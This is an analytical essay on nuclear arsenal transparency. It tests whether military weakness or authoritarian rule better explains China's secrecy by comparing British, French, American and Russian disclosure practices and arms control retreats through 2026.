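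On 19 November 2026 Xi met Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Ten days earlier, Williams's *Trilateral “Denuclearization”* (2026) had urged Washington to use such talks to promote transparency. The joint statement contained no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

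The dialogue also has a precedent, since the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France through the P5 process since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) makes this point and calls the agreement "useful but woefully insufficient".

On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that China was willing to stop building nuclear weapons but asked in return whether the United States would cut its own by 2,000. If his account is right, China has specified how large a cut it wants. That cut would reduce the usable American stockpile from about 3,700 warheads to about 1,700, still almost three times China's present total. But Trump was paraphrasing a private conversation and did not say whether the cut could include retired warheads, of which the United States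 has more than 1,000.

The other detail is that Xi's statement at the summit called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not mention China's condition for joining arms control talks. China has long refused to join until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, and the white paper had repeated this condition a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Trump wants to talk nuclear disarmament with China and Russia* (October 2026) described the usual argument for it, that China's arsenal is too far behind the other two.

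Xi may have been avoiding an argument with two guests, so the omission does not prove that policy has changed. The omission would become important if China then discussed limits without first seeing American and Russian cuts. Any freeze would also raise the question of transparency, because nobody can check that China has stopped at a certain number without knowing that number.

### Is China still too weak to be open?

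A defender of the weakness explanation can point out that the United States has about six times as many usable warheads as China. China's submarines are also noisy, and many of its silos may be empty. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that some silo lids did not work properly because of corruption. If so, China had a reason to hide its force's weaknesses while it finished the build-up.

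Zhang gives the best account of why China might still feel weak. China built its nuclear force in the 1970s and 1980s with the Soviet Union in mind. Once that force could strike back at Soviet cities, China judged it sufficient and stopped building. China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but that mattered little while the two countries were close to being allies. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and it decided how large the new force would be during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. On Zhang's account, China is still pursuing its old goal of being able to strike back reliably, but against a much more capable enemy.

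Zhao doubts that American weapons were the main cause of the build-up. China did not greatly expand its forces after Ronald Reagan announced a missile shield in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such shields in 2002. Zhang's account can explain this, since Beijing did not yet regard the United States as its main adversary in either year. Zhao's stronger objection is that shortly before researchers found the silos, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were still saying that the existing deterrent was largely credible. If they were right, China did not need hundreds of new silos for its missiles to survive.

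But the two men are mostly arguing about why China is building, and a government can arm out of fear and keep quiet about it for some other reason. Zhao also argues that if China was responding to American weapons, it had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. Instead it denied that a build-up was happening. China may have wanted to avoid provoking the United States before the new force was ready. That could explain the early denials, but denials became less useful once anyone could buy pictures of the silos.

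Kardon, The Diplomat and Li Bin predicted that China would become more open once it no longer had to fear losing its whole force in a surprise attack. Their predictions have a different problem, because that condition now seems to hold. Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles, because mobile launchers can hide in tunnels across a vast mountainous area.

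Keeping the number of warheads secret also protects a larger force less. Suppose an attacker could destroy 95 per cent of the Chinese warheads it knew about. When China had 20 single-warhead missiles, one would have survived, or three if the attacker had overlooked two others. With 400 warheads on long-range missiles, 20 would survive, or 22 if the attacker overlooked two others. The 95 per cent is invented, but at any similar rate the two extra warheads would not change whether the larger force deterred a president.

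China can now hide missiles among the empty silos in its silo fields. If about 100 of the 320 silos hold missiles and nobody outside China knows which ones, China could announce its total without revealing where any of the missiles are. Li Bin expected China to reach this position.

China could still have military reasons to hide the total. American planners could use it to decide how many interceptors a missile shield needs, and a figure published halfway through the build-up would show how fast China was building. China's leaders may also consider their force less safe than outsiders do. Zhao (2026) explains in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that American debates about disarming an enemy with a first strike, and official talk of limiting the damage from retaliation, have convinced Beijing that Washington plans to fight nuclear wars. That fear might last long after Chinese missiles could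 survive an attack.

So the argument that China hides its total to save its missiles from a surprise attack now looks weak. The argument that it is buying time could still be right, because the build-up is unfinished. Mastro's version could be too, since it tied greater openness to parity with the United States in the whole region. But CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a survey by an American research organisation, found that most Chinese writers on deterrence thought China did not need to match the American arsenal, as long as each country remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation. By that standard, China would find it hard to justify waiting for equal numbers before publishing a total.

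### Secrecy inside the Chinese government

The build-up has been secret within China too. In 2019 Fu Cong, the foreign ministry official who defended China's need for ambiguity, told an international conference that launching on warning of an attack would be incompatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. According to Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, Fu apparently did not know that the armed forces were pursuing the ability to do this. Senior diplomats who spoke with Zhao were often unaware of authoritative military texts that contemplate nuclear threats against conventional attacks.

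Zhao connects this to the way Xi governs. As Xi gathered power, the experts who had long advised on nuclear policy lost influence, and policymaking became more closed. Xi also lifted earlier leaders' limits on the military's nuclear plans, and his support protects the armed forces from outside scrutiny. If only Xi's inner circle knows the plan, few other officials can explain it to foreigners or argue for revealing it.

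This is some of the better evidence for the regime explanation, because fear of the United States cannot easily explain why China's own arms control officials know so little. But governments of every kind restrict nuclear plans to a few people, and telling more diplomats would increase the risk of leaks. Zhao also relies partly on private conversations that others cannot check. And Xi concentrated power in the same years as the build-up, so the timing alone does not establish which one caused the secrecy.

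Corruption in the Rocket Force, the service that runs China's land-based missiles, is just as hard to interpret. The government removed the force's commander, political commissar and other senior officers in 2023 after an investigation. In April and May 2024, satellites photographed temporary covers over more than 30 silos at one of the fields, probably while workers repaired the lids. China had a military reason not to tell a rival that its missiles might not launch, and a domestic reason to say little about how officers had wasted money on one of Xi's important programmes. Secrecy may also have made the corruption worse, since no outsider could inspect the work.

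China's old nuclear tests are a clearer case, because the details can hardly help an attacker now. A Japanese professor, Takada Jun, estimated in 2009 that fallout from tests in the 1960s and 1970s had killed at least 190,000 people. He assumed that the biggest bombs had exploded on the ground, which produces especially heavy fallout. An earlier book by Hui Zhang found that they had exploded high in the air, most at about 3,000 metres or above, so the true toll was probably much lower. Zhao blames Beijing's secrecy for the suspicion. Publishing the heights decades ago would have helped the government's reputation, which suggests that it withheld them more out of habit than because of any calculation about foreign attack or domestic unrest.

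That habit has exceptions. Zhang reconstructed all 46 of China's nuclear tests from open sources. In 2019 a Beijing university press published an autobiographical novel by Shijie Wei, who had worked in the weapons programme for 26 years. The novel describes how political campaigns under Mao ruined scientists' lives. By allowing the book, the leadership showed that it was not determined to hide every embarrassing fact about the programme.

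Secrecy may also be a bargaining tool. According to Zhao, Chinese officials want the United States to accept the legitimacy of their political system and respect what they call China's core interests before the two countries address nuclear issues. China ended the talks in response to American arms transfers to Taiwan, which fits this explanation well because the transfers did not make China's missiles any easier to destroy. A better political relationship might then bring some openness even if China's strength and government stayed the same, as it did in the 1980s, when American visitors toured Chinese weapons laboratories.

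Kristensen and colleagues are more confident in their figures for China than in those for India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, although India and Israel have elected governments. This is partly because Chinese missile bases follow standard layouts that analysts have learned to recognise, so the confidence owes little to Chinese openness. Still, the comparison is evidence against the claim that authoritarian rule alone determines how much the world knows about an arsenal. Kristensen and Korda add that nuclear-armed states in general have been growing less transparent, which makes China's failure to open up less distinctive than it would have been in 2010.

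### What would prove each explanation wrong

To be tested, each explanation needs a force level at which evidence could prove it wrong. For the weakness explanation, a suitable level is about 1,000 warheads, with most of the new silos full and a quieter class of submarine on patrol. China would then have dealt with its main military problems, though it would still have far fewer warheads than the United States. Three years without growth should be enough to show that the build-up has finished, though the choice of three years is a judgement.

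| Explanation | Force level | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| China hides its total because its force is still too weak | About 1,000 warheads, with full silos and quieter submarines | China still publishes no total or ceiling three years after growth stops |
| China is waiting for military parity in its region, as Mastro argues | About 1,500 warheads and a regional balance that both sides describe as even | China resists transparency as much as before |
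| A safer force should already have brought openness, so weakness was never the main cause | Any level up to about 1,000 warheads | China publishes a total or ceiling with no change in how it is governed, which would mean that openness was only late |
| Secrecy protects the build-up while it lasts | The present 620 or any later total | China announces its planned final size while still building, or hides just as much three years after it stops |
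| Secrecy serves Xi's centralised rule | The present 620 or any later total | Xi publishes a total or admits inspectors without loosening political control |

The figure of 1,500 warheads is the Pentagon's projection for China's arsenal in 2035. It is close to the 1,550 deployed long-range warheads that New START allowed the United States, so China could hardly call itself a small nuclear power if it had that many. The regional balance is harder to measure.

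Some of these tests could produce results well before 2030. Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon but recommends narrower steps, including some on transparency. In the dialogue agreed at Shenzhen, China could offer to resume its plutonium reports, or announce a ceiling of the kind Wu recommended, set high enough to allow the build-up the Pentagon expects. If China refused even that, anyone defending its secrecy would have to explain how the number could help an attacker.

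## Britain and France: democracies with small forces

For most of the 2010s Britain, France and China each had roughly 200 to 300 nuclear warheads. Britain and France published figures and China did not, as the regime explanation would predict. Britain and France have since become more secretive while remaining democracies. Britain also opposed arms inspections in the early 1930s, and its ministers left unusually frank records of their reasons.

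### Britain's empty cupboard, 1932–33

In 1932 governments met in Geneva to negotiate limits on all kinds of armaments. Unlike limits on battleships, limits on armies and air forces were hard to check from outside. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and an aircraft factory could switch from civilian to military production, so these limits needed inspectors. British officials had seen that inspection could work in Germany, where the Allies had supervised disarmament after the First World War. As that supervision wound down in the 1920s, they worried about how to monitor German forces without it.

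They did not want inspectors in Britain, though, partly because the Admiralty feared revealing its depleted stocks and partly because ministers worried about what France would think if it saw them. Coe and Vaynman also quote the record of a ministerial meeting in June 1933, in which the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, described the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked, and one speaker argued that rigorous inspection would show the French that this promise was "of no use at all".

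So Britain was hiding its weakness from a friend as well as from possible enemies. A guarantee it could not honour might still reassure France and deter Germany, as long as nobody inspected Britain's military stores.

These papers are strong evidence that a democracy can keep military secrets because it is weak. Under the regime explanation, Britain had little reason to resist inspection, because it had a free press, an elected parliament and no coup to fear. The ministers were speaking in private, and what they said reflected badly on their own armed forces. They also wanted to hide information that a foreign military planner could use, such as low stocks and gaps in the country's defences.

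Ministers discussed this motive among themselves but did not reveal it in public, so a historian with only the public record would not have found it. In December 1933 a member of parliament asked Anthony Eden, then a junior foreign minister, whether the government stood by the principle of permanent supervision of armaments. Eden told him to look up an earlier speech, according to the official record of debates (Hansard, 1933). The following July the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied to a similar question that "no Government has explicitly rejected the principle" (Hansard, 1934). That may have been literally true, since governments could accept supervision in principle and attach conditions to it.

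The case has limits. Empty stores would also have embarrassed ministers in front of voters, though the passages Coe and Vaynman quote concern foreign governments. Britain was weak only relative to its commitments, since it still had one of the world's two largest navies. And Coe and Vaynman blame British resistance for the failure of general disarmament, but Germany's walkout from the conference in October 1933 surely also mattered.

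France, also a democracy, insisted on inspections because it had the stronger army and wanted proof that Germany was not catching up. Two democracies thus took opposite positions in the same negotiations, and their military situations explain the difference much better than their forms of government do.

### What the two governments published about their nuclear weapons

Britain began giving regular nuclear figures in its Strategic Defence Review of 1998, where it promised to keep fewer than 200 "operationally available" (ready for use) warheads. In 2010 it gave its total number of warheads for the first time. Hartwell and Spilman (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, treat that year's figures as a leading example of voluntary openness. The British government funded their study, but the figures are not in dispute.

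In France, President Nicolas Sarkozy set a limit of 300 warheads in 2008, and in February 2015 his successor, François Hollande, went further by listing the missiles that carried them. France had also closed its land-based missile site on the Plateau d'Albion and its plants for making bomb material at Pierrelatte and Marcoule. In 2008 and 2009 it showed foreign diplomats, outside experts and journalists round the two plants.

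| Year | Government | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Britain | Fewer than 200 operational warheads |
| 2008 | France | Fewer than 300 warheads in total |
| 2010 | Britain | No more than 225 warheads in total and fewer than 160 operational, with a plan to cut the total to 180 |
| 2015 | France | 300 warheads, three sets of 16 submarine missiles and 54 air-launched cruise missiles |
| 2015 | Britain | The plan for 180 warheads again |
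| 2021 | Britain | A new ceiling of 260, but no more operational figures |
| 2026 | France | An increase of unstated size, and no more figures |

Most of these numbers are upper limits. A government that promises "no more than 225" can build or dismantle 30 warheads without telling anyone, as long as it stays within the limit. Unlike the United States, neither country has published the full history of its stockpile, according to *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that estimates the size of nuclear arsenals.

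The French site visits were more unusual, since few nuclear states have let foreigners into the plants where they made bomb material. But France had stopped using these plants, so visitors could confirm that production had ended there without learning anything about the missiles France still had.

### Why disclosure cost them so little

Both countries rely mainly on submarines, so a rival gains little from knowing the size of their stockpiles. If a surprise attack destroyed every British warhead on land and every submarine in port, Britain would still have the submarine on patrol, which from 2010 was to carry up to 40 warheads. Those warheads would survive whether Britain had 180 in total or 225. France has likewise kept at least one missile submarine at sea since 1972, whereas China had no comparable force in 2008.

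Their alliance with the United States also made disclosure safer. Britain has committed its nuclear force to the defence of NATO since 1962 and works with the United States on missiles and warheads. France also belongs to NATO, although it keeps its nuclear force outside the alliance's nuclear arrangements.

Publishing did the two governments little harm, and it had benefits, one of them diplomatic. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 promised to pursue disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire such weapons. In 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Hartwell and Spilman explain that many states without nuclear weapons gave up leverage by agreeing to this, and wanted new ways of holding the nuclear powers to account in return. Publishing a shrinking total was an easy way for Britain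 and France to show that they were keeping their promise. China faced the same demand for accountability but did not meet it.

### Britain's partial retreat in 2021

In March 2021 the British government dropped its plan to cut its nuclear stockpile to 180 warheads and raised the ceiling from 225 to 260. The new ceiling was 16 per cent above the old one and 44 per cent above the abandoned target. The government also stopped publishing the numbers of operational warheads, deployed warheads and deployed missiles. Outside researchers thought Britain had about 195 warheads at the time, of which 120 were operational, according to Reif and Bugos (2021), in *UK to Increase Cap on Nuclear Warhead Stockpile*.

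The government blamed a worsening security environment, including "technological and doctrinal threats". The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told the BBC that Russia had been investing in missile defences and new offensive weapons.

His reference to missile defences helps explain what Britain chose to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that Russia wanted two interceptors for every incoming warhead. It would need 80 interceptors against a submarine with 40 warheads, but 160 if it thought the submarine might carry as many as 80. The number of warheads on a patrolling submarine therefore matters more to an enemy than the size of the national stockpile. Britain hid the first and kept publishing a ceiling for the second, as one would expect of a government worried about foreign attack.

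The change was also politically convenient, because without operational figures critics would find it harder to tell how quickly Britain was moving towards its new ceiling of 260 warheads. Russia, Germany and a spokesman for the UN secretary-general had all criticised the increase. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, complained that the government had not explained "when, why, or for what strategic purpose" it wanted more warheads. A prime minister's spokesperson replied that 260 was "a ceiling, not a target". No document shows that ministers wanted to avoid further arguments like this, but the military reason was the more respectable one to give in public.

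### Macron stops publishing figures

France went further on 2 March 2026. At the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads. In the next sentence he said that France would no longer give figures for its arsenal, "pour couper court à toute spéculation" (to cut short any speculation).

In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026) justified the larger arsenal by citing rivals' improving defences, the rise of regional powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the possibility that France's adversaries would coordinate. His only reason for withholding the numbers was the phrase about speculation, which is strange because people speculate most about what a government will not tell them.

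Others have suggested reasons for the decision. *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026), from the Washington research organisation CSIS, compares it with Britain's in 2021 and interprets it as an attempt to make adversaries less certain and more afraid. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) similarly describes a return to strategic uncertainty as part of deterrence. Both readings are plausible, but Macron did not give even a loose ceiling of, say, 500 warheads, which would still have left plenty of uncertainty.

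A better explanation may be France's offer to its allies. In the same speech Macron proposed "forward deterrence", under which European partners could join French nuclear exercises and temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. CSIS thinks France wanted a larger arsenal partly to reassure these partners, who were used to an American deterrent many times the size of the French one. Announcing a total of 320 or 350 warheads might have disappointed them. Similarly, the British ministers of 1933 had made a promise to an ally and did not want anyone to count the forces behind it.

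The similarity is limited, because France was showing its allies more as it told the public less. Senior British officials had watched a French nuclear exercise the previous winter, and Germany was to visit strategic sites within the year. France was choosing whom to trust with information rather than withholding it out of habit.

Doubts about American protection also help to explain the timing. *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026) links the new policy to fears that the United States might not defend Europe against Russia. In January President Trump had said he was not sure that NATO would come to America's aid, and under the new US defence strategy, Europe was to take the main responsibility for its own defence. If American protection had made it safer for France to be open about its forces, that safety was now less certain.

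French officials did not present any of this as a retreat from disarmament. The press dossier for the speech, *Dossier préparatoire au discours du Président de la République* (2026), has a section on France's "exemplarité" (exemplary record) on disarmament and non-proliferation. But the left-wing newspaper L'Humanité (2026) called the end of published figures a real break with transparency.

### Disclosure by the strongest democracy

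The United States has been erratic about publishing its warhead totals, although it would be expected to publish them readily if weakness were the main reason for withholding them. The Clinton administration released some historical totals in the 1990s. In May 2010 the Obama administration announced that the country had 5,113 warheads as of the previous September, and released the yearly totals back to 1962. A Pentagon official said that openness would help efforts to prevent proliferation and negotiate further arms control, according to FAS's *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*.

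The United States released new figures every year through 2018, including one under the first Trump administration, which stopped the releases in 2019. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019), an unnamed official told FAS that almost a decade of disclosure had not persuaded Russia to reciprocate, and that the Pentagon also wanted more transparency from China. So the United States withheld its number as a bargaining move, as China may also do.

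The Biden administration published a total of 3,750 nuclear warheads in 2021, then refused FAS's requests for the next three years' figures. In 2024 it announced a total of 3,748, according to FAS's *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*.

These refusals concealed very little. Before the government revealed the 2009 total, FAS had estimated it at 5,200, an error of less than 2 per cent. Its estimate for 2023 was only 40 warheads too low. Russia presumably knew at least as much. The simplest explanation for the reversals is that no law required the government to publish the figure, so each administration could decide for itself.

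Even so, a private group could ask for the figure, receive a formal refusal, criticise the refusal publicly and ask again. American officials have also taken foreign diplomats and academics on tours of weapons laboratories to show them how the United States maintains its warheads without full nuclear tests.

### The 2026 treaty conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review how well states are keeping the treaty. Before the conference in April and May 2026, many wanted regular, comparable reports from the nuclear powers. The Non-Aligned Movement, the largest group in the treaty, asked for the number, type and status of warheads, the number of missiles and other delivery vehicles, and the amount of material produced for weapons.

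The democracies had seemed more willing than the others to accept transparency. In 2023 China, Russia and Iran rejected draft recommendations on reporting. At a preparatory meeting in 2025, France supported compulsory discussions of the nuclear powers' national reports, open to other governments and to civil society. The United States supported such discussions only if all five nuclear powers took part. Britain's support was vaguer than it had been the year before, and Britain and the United States both opposed any timetable for disarmament. All three governments criticised Chinese secrecy.

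At the conference itself, the five NPT nuclear powers worked together. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five methodically removed specific commitments from the draft agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that they cut even mild requests for them to be more transparent and accountable. A highly critical commentary by InDepthNews (2026) gives two examples: a call for "equal" transparency by the nuclear powers disappeared from the text, and a plan to question them in open session was changed to private meetings.

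On 21 May, the day before the conference ended, the United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement urging all five nuclear powers to hold talks that would "promote mutual transparency". They wanted to learn about Russian and Chinese forces and were willing to share information in return. They were much less keen on being obliged to give information to states that had no nuclear weapons and nothing to offer in exchange.

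The conference failed mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on how to describe Iran's nuclear programme. Its president then asked the members to agree at least on a better procedure for future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that. The last draft of the main agreement included "structured, in-person discussions" of the nuclear powers' reports at the next conference, in 2031.

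The drafting dispute fits neither explanation. All five nuclear powers preferred weaker obligations, although they include democracies and autocracies, and two have enormous arsenals while the other three have much smaller ones. They shared an interest in not having to answer to the other members. The final step is better evidence for the regime explanation, since the two authoritarian powers rejected a procedure that Chatham House does not accuse the three democracies of opposing. But the democracies could safely support discussions that their rivals were likely to block, and their own willingness to answer was never tested.

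### How the comparison with China comes out

Submarines and allies explain only part of the difference between China and the two European democracies. China could safely have announced the loose ceiling that Wu Riqiang recommended, and the British limits were of this kind. For at least a decade, three governments with arsenals of similar size had a fairly harmless way to be more open, and only the two democracies used it. That favours the regime explanation, though India, also a democracy, has never published a total.

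The later retreats favour the weakness explanation, but only if weakness includes how threatened a state feels and who would help it, as well as how many warheads it has. Britain and France had far fewer warheads than Russia during all the years when they were publishing figures, so being weaker did not by itself make them secretive. They became more secretive when they thought the danger was growing and, in France's case, when an ally looked less reliable. Warhead numbers alone would not have predicted either change.

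Wanting credit for disarmament probably also encouraged governments to publish warhead totals, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Britain in 2010 and France in 2008 disclosed their totals while announcing cuts, and both became more secretive when they decided to increase their arsenals. China has had no cuts to announce. This motive would explain a good deal without reference to weakness or regime type. But the first Trump administration stopped publishing while the American stockpile was still shrinking, and Britain announced its higher ceiling even though doing so was bound to attract criticism.

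Hartwell and Spilman conclude that democracy is "neither a necessary nor sufficient condition" for nuclear transparency. The French case supports their conclusion, because since March 2026 France has published no more about the size of its arsenal than China has. Democracy may still make disclosure more likely, and it does affect what else outsiders can learn.

### What parliaments, auditors and the press still reveal

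The British government still gives Parliament an annual report on the renewal of its nuclear force, and Parliament voted on whether to replace the submarines. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending on Parliament's behalf, can criticise the programme in detail. In 2020 it reported that three building projects for the nuclear programme, including a plant for assembling warheads, had gone £1.35 billion over budget. Taxpayers can learn from such a report that officials managed the work badly, but a rival can learn little from it about how to attack Britain.

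In France, a month after Macron's speech, the defence committee of the lower house questioned outside researchers about nuclear deterrence and published the transcript (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2026). In the speech, Macron named a new type of submarine missile already in service and said that the first next-generation submarine would sail in 2036. Outsiders have to infer most such details about China's submarines. French critics were vocal before the speech, but Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, finds that a relative political consensus survived it. An elected parliament that broadly agrees with the president is unlikely to force him to publish a number.

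Democratic governments also hide nuclear failures from their own legislators. In June 2016 a British submarine's test of a Trident missile failed off Florida. The government did not tell members of parliament, who voted the following month to replace the submarines that carry those missiles. Ministers had a military reason for silence, since news of a failed test might encourage an enemy, but silence also suited them because they were asking for a great deal of money. The Sunday Times revealed the failure in January 2017, and ministers then had to face questions in the House of Commons. By contrast, American intelligence revealed the faulty lids on China's missile silos.

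## Russia's retreat from arms control transparency

Russia retreated much further from transparency than Britain and France, which only stopped publishing numbers. After the Cold War, Russia let foreign officers inspect its army bases, fly over its territory and count the warheads on its missiles. It ended all three practices between 2007 and 2023.

Russia's retreat helps to separate the effect of weakness from that of form of government because Russia's conventional forces were weaker than NATO's, but it was about equal to the United States in long-range nuclear weapons. Yet in 2022 it refused inspections of those nuclear weapons. Its government also became more repressive during the retreat, and from 2014 it was fighting a war in Ukraine that it wanted to conceal.

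| Date | What Russia did | What other governments lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | Data on Russian tanks, guns and aircraft in Europe, and inspections to check the data |
| From 2014 | Arranged very large exercises so that no observers had to attend | A close view of how Russia was moving and training its troops |
| December 2021 | Left the Open Skies Treaty | The right to photograph Russia from the air |
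| Early 2022 | Stopped hosting visits under the Vienna Document | Checks on Russian army units and on activity in chosen areas |
| August 2022 | Refused inspections under New START | Up to 18 visits a year to nuclear bases |
| January 2023 | Refused the yearly Vienna Document data exchange | Figures on the size and equipment of its forces |
| February 2023 | Suspended New START | Twice-yearly nuclear data and most notifications |
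| November 2023 | Left the CFE Treaty and revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban | Nothing that Russia was still providing |
| February 2026 | Saw New START expire | The legal limits, and any right to resume inspections |

### Tanks, troops and exercises

The CFE Treaty of 1990 set equal limits on the heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its members eliminated more than 72,000 pieces of equipment under unprecedented verification rules, according to *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (Rosa Hernández, 2023). The Warsaw Pact then dissolved and NATO began to expand, so in 1999 the members agreed on an updated version. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it. The United States and its allies withheld ratification because Russia still had troops in Moldova and Georgia that it had promised to withdraw.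 Russia replied that ratification did not depend on this promise, and complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia were not subject to any limits.

Fear of a growing rival alliance fits the weakness explanation. But suspending the treaty freed Russia from both the limits and the inspections, so it is hard to tell which it objected to more. Russia had exceeded the limits in the Caucasus since 1994 because of its wars in Chechnya. It kept attending the treaty's consultative group until 2015, which suggests it still hoped to bargain. In 2011 the United States stopped meeting some of its treaty obligations to Russia.

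Belarus was also authoritarian and far weaker than NATO, but neither condition had made it leave the treaty by May 2023. The researcher Alexander Graef pointed out then that the remaining members, including Belarus, still put a lot of effort into carrying out the treaty, and that its value lay in the inspections and exchanges of information.

Under the Vienna Document, an agreement on routine military activity among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a state that holds an exercise with more than 13,000 troops has to invite observers. *Beyond Zapad 2017* (Litzenberger, 2017) describes how Russia avoided this requirement. For Russia's Kavkaz exercise of 2016, the state news agency TASS reported that more than 120,000 soldiers and civilians had taken part, but no more than 12,500 in the southern area at any one time. For Zapad 2017, Belarus declared 12,700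 troops, while other Russian units trained to the north and south.

Russia also used an exception for "snap" exercises, which a government may begin without advance notice if the troops had none. In February 2014, a snap exercise with 150,000 troops near Ukraine helped hide the seizure of Crimea. Weakness doesn't explain this secrecy, since Russia was much stronger than Ukraine. A state planning a surprise attack has a reason to hide its preparations, whatever its strength or form of government.

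Some of the evasion may have started earlier. NATO officials told Litzenberger, a former American deputy envoy to the alliance, that Russia had declared fewer than 13,000 troops for every exercise since 1991, though in the 1990s that may often have been true. Litzenberger also suggests that Russia wanted to control what outsiders saw of its new weapons. Equipment failures could embarrass the Kremlin and also interest an enemy. A new tank stalled on Red Square during a parade rehearsal in 2015, and a helicopter accidentally fired at spectators during the Zapad 2017 exercise.

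In 2021 Russia refused to explain its build-up near Ukraine, although it let Swiss inspectors into the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In early 2022, before the full-scale invasion, it stopped hosting visits, citing Covid-19. It was franker after the invasion, when the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that without trust, verification became "a source of intelligence information". In January 2023 Russia's delegate in Vienna wrote that any data Russia supplied would reach Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which had stopped sharing their own data with Russia.

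That is a good military reason, since few governments at war would send the enemy a list of their units. But an official quoted in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) said that Ukraine had also announced it would not take part, and then supplied its data late. Ukraine therefore reported when Russia did not, despite having the weaker army. The comparison is loose, because Ukraine depended on many of the governments that received its report.

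### Open Skies after the Americans left

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 put into practice the idea Khrushchev had refused in 1955. Its 34 members could fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's whole territory. By 2014, according to SIPRI, the United States was complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad (Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania) and along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The Trump administration withdrew the United States from the treaty in November 2020.

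After the United States left the Treaty on Open Skies, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and pass the pictures to Washington. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Moscow demanded that the allies promise in writing, by 1 January 2021, not to share the pictures and to let Russia photograph American bases in Europe. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. Russia then began to withdraw, but said for months that it might reconsider if the United States came back.

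Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty as a candidate, but he did not reverse it as president. His State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia continued to violate would send the "wrong message". Rejoining would also have required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a legally doubtful way to avoid that vote. On 27 May 2021 Washington informed Moscow that it would not return, and Russia gave formal notice of its own withdrawal three weeks later.

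Russia lost a good deal by leaving the Open Skies Treaty. It had flown 646 missions and received 449, according to its own *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021). It also stayed for 19 years and left only after the United States did, which a government that wanted above all to hide would not have done. Sokov (2021), in *THE U.S. WITHDRAWAL FROM THE OPEN SKIES TREATY*, attributes the decision to politics and to worry about U.S. allies sharing data, which is a concern about unequal exposure.

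The withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021, a date set automatically by the notice Russia gave in June. The timing is therefore not evidence of a link to the Russian troops then gathering around Ukraine.

### Nuclear inspections and the war in Ukraine

New START, which entered into force in 2011, let the United States and Russia each make 18 inspections a year. They also exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identifying number, and told each other when they moved one. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

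Russia and the United States agreed to stop New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When Washington moved to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt from inspection. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) blamed sanctions. The ministry said that America's allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors and that transit countries had tightened their visa rules, while American inspectors faced no such obstacles. It also mentioned Covid-19 and promised to lift the exemption once the two sides had solved these problems.

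American officials replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming, and that the United States had provided the visas and transport they needed. They also said the exemption clause was meant for difficulties at a particular site, and Russia had named none. The closed airspace was inconvenient, but if travel had been the main obstacle, Russia would have wanted to settle it at the treaty commission's meeting that November. Russia called off the meeting days before it was due to start, citing the bad state of relations.

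President Vladimir Putin gave a weightier reason when he announced the suspension on 21 February 2023. He said Western specialists had helped Ukraine equip the drones it had used to try to hit Russia's strategic bomber bases, and that it was absurd for NATO countries to ask to inspect those bases as well. An inspector can see where the bombers stand and what protects them, so the same visit had become more dangerous for Russia even though it had as many nuclear weapons as before. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, with the danger coming from a third country that the inspectors' government was arming.

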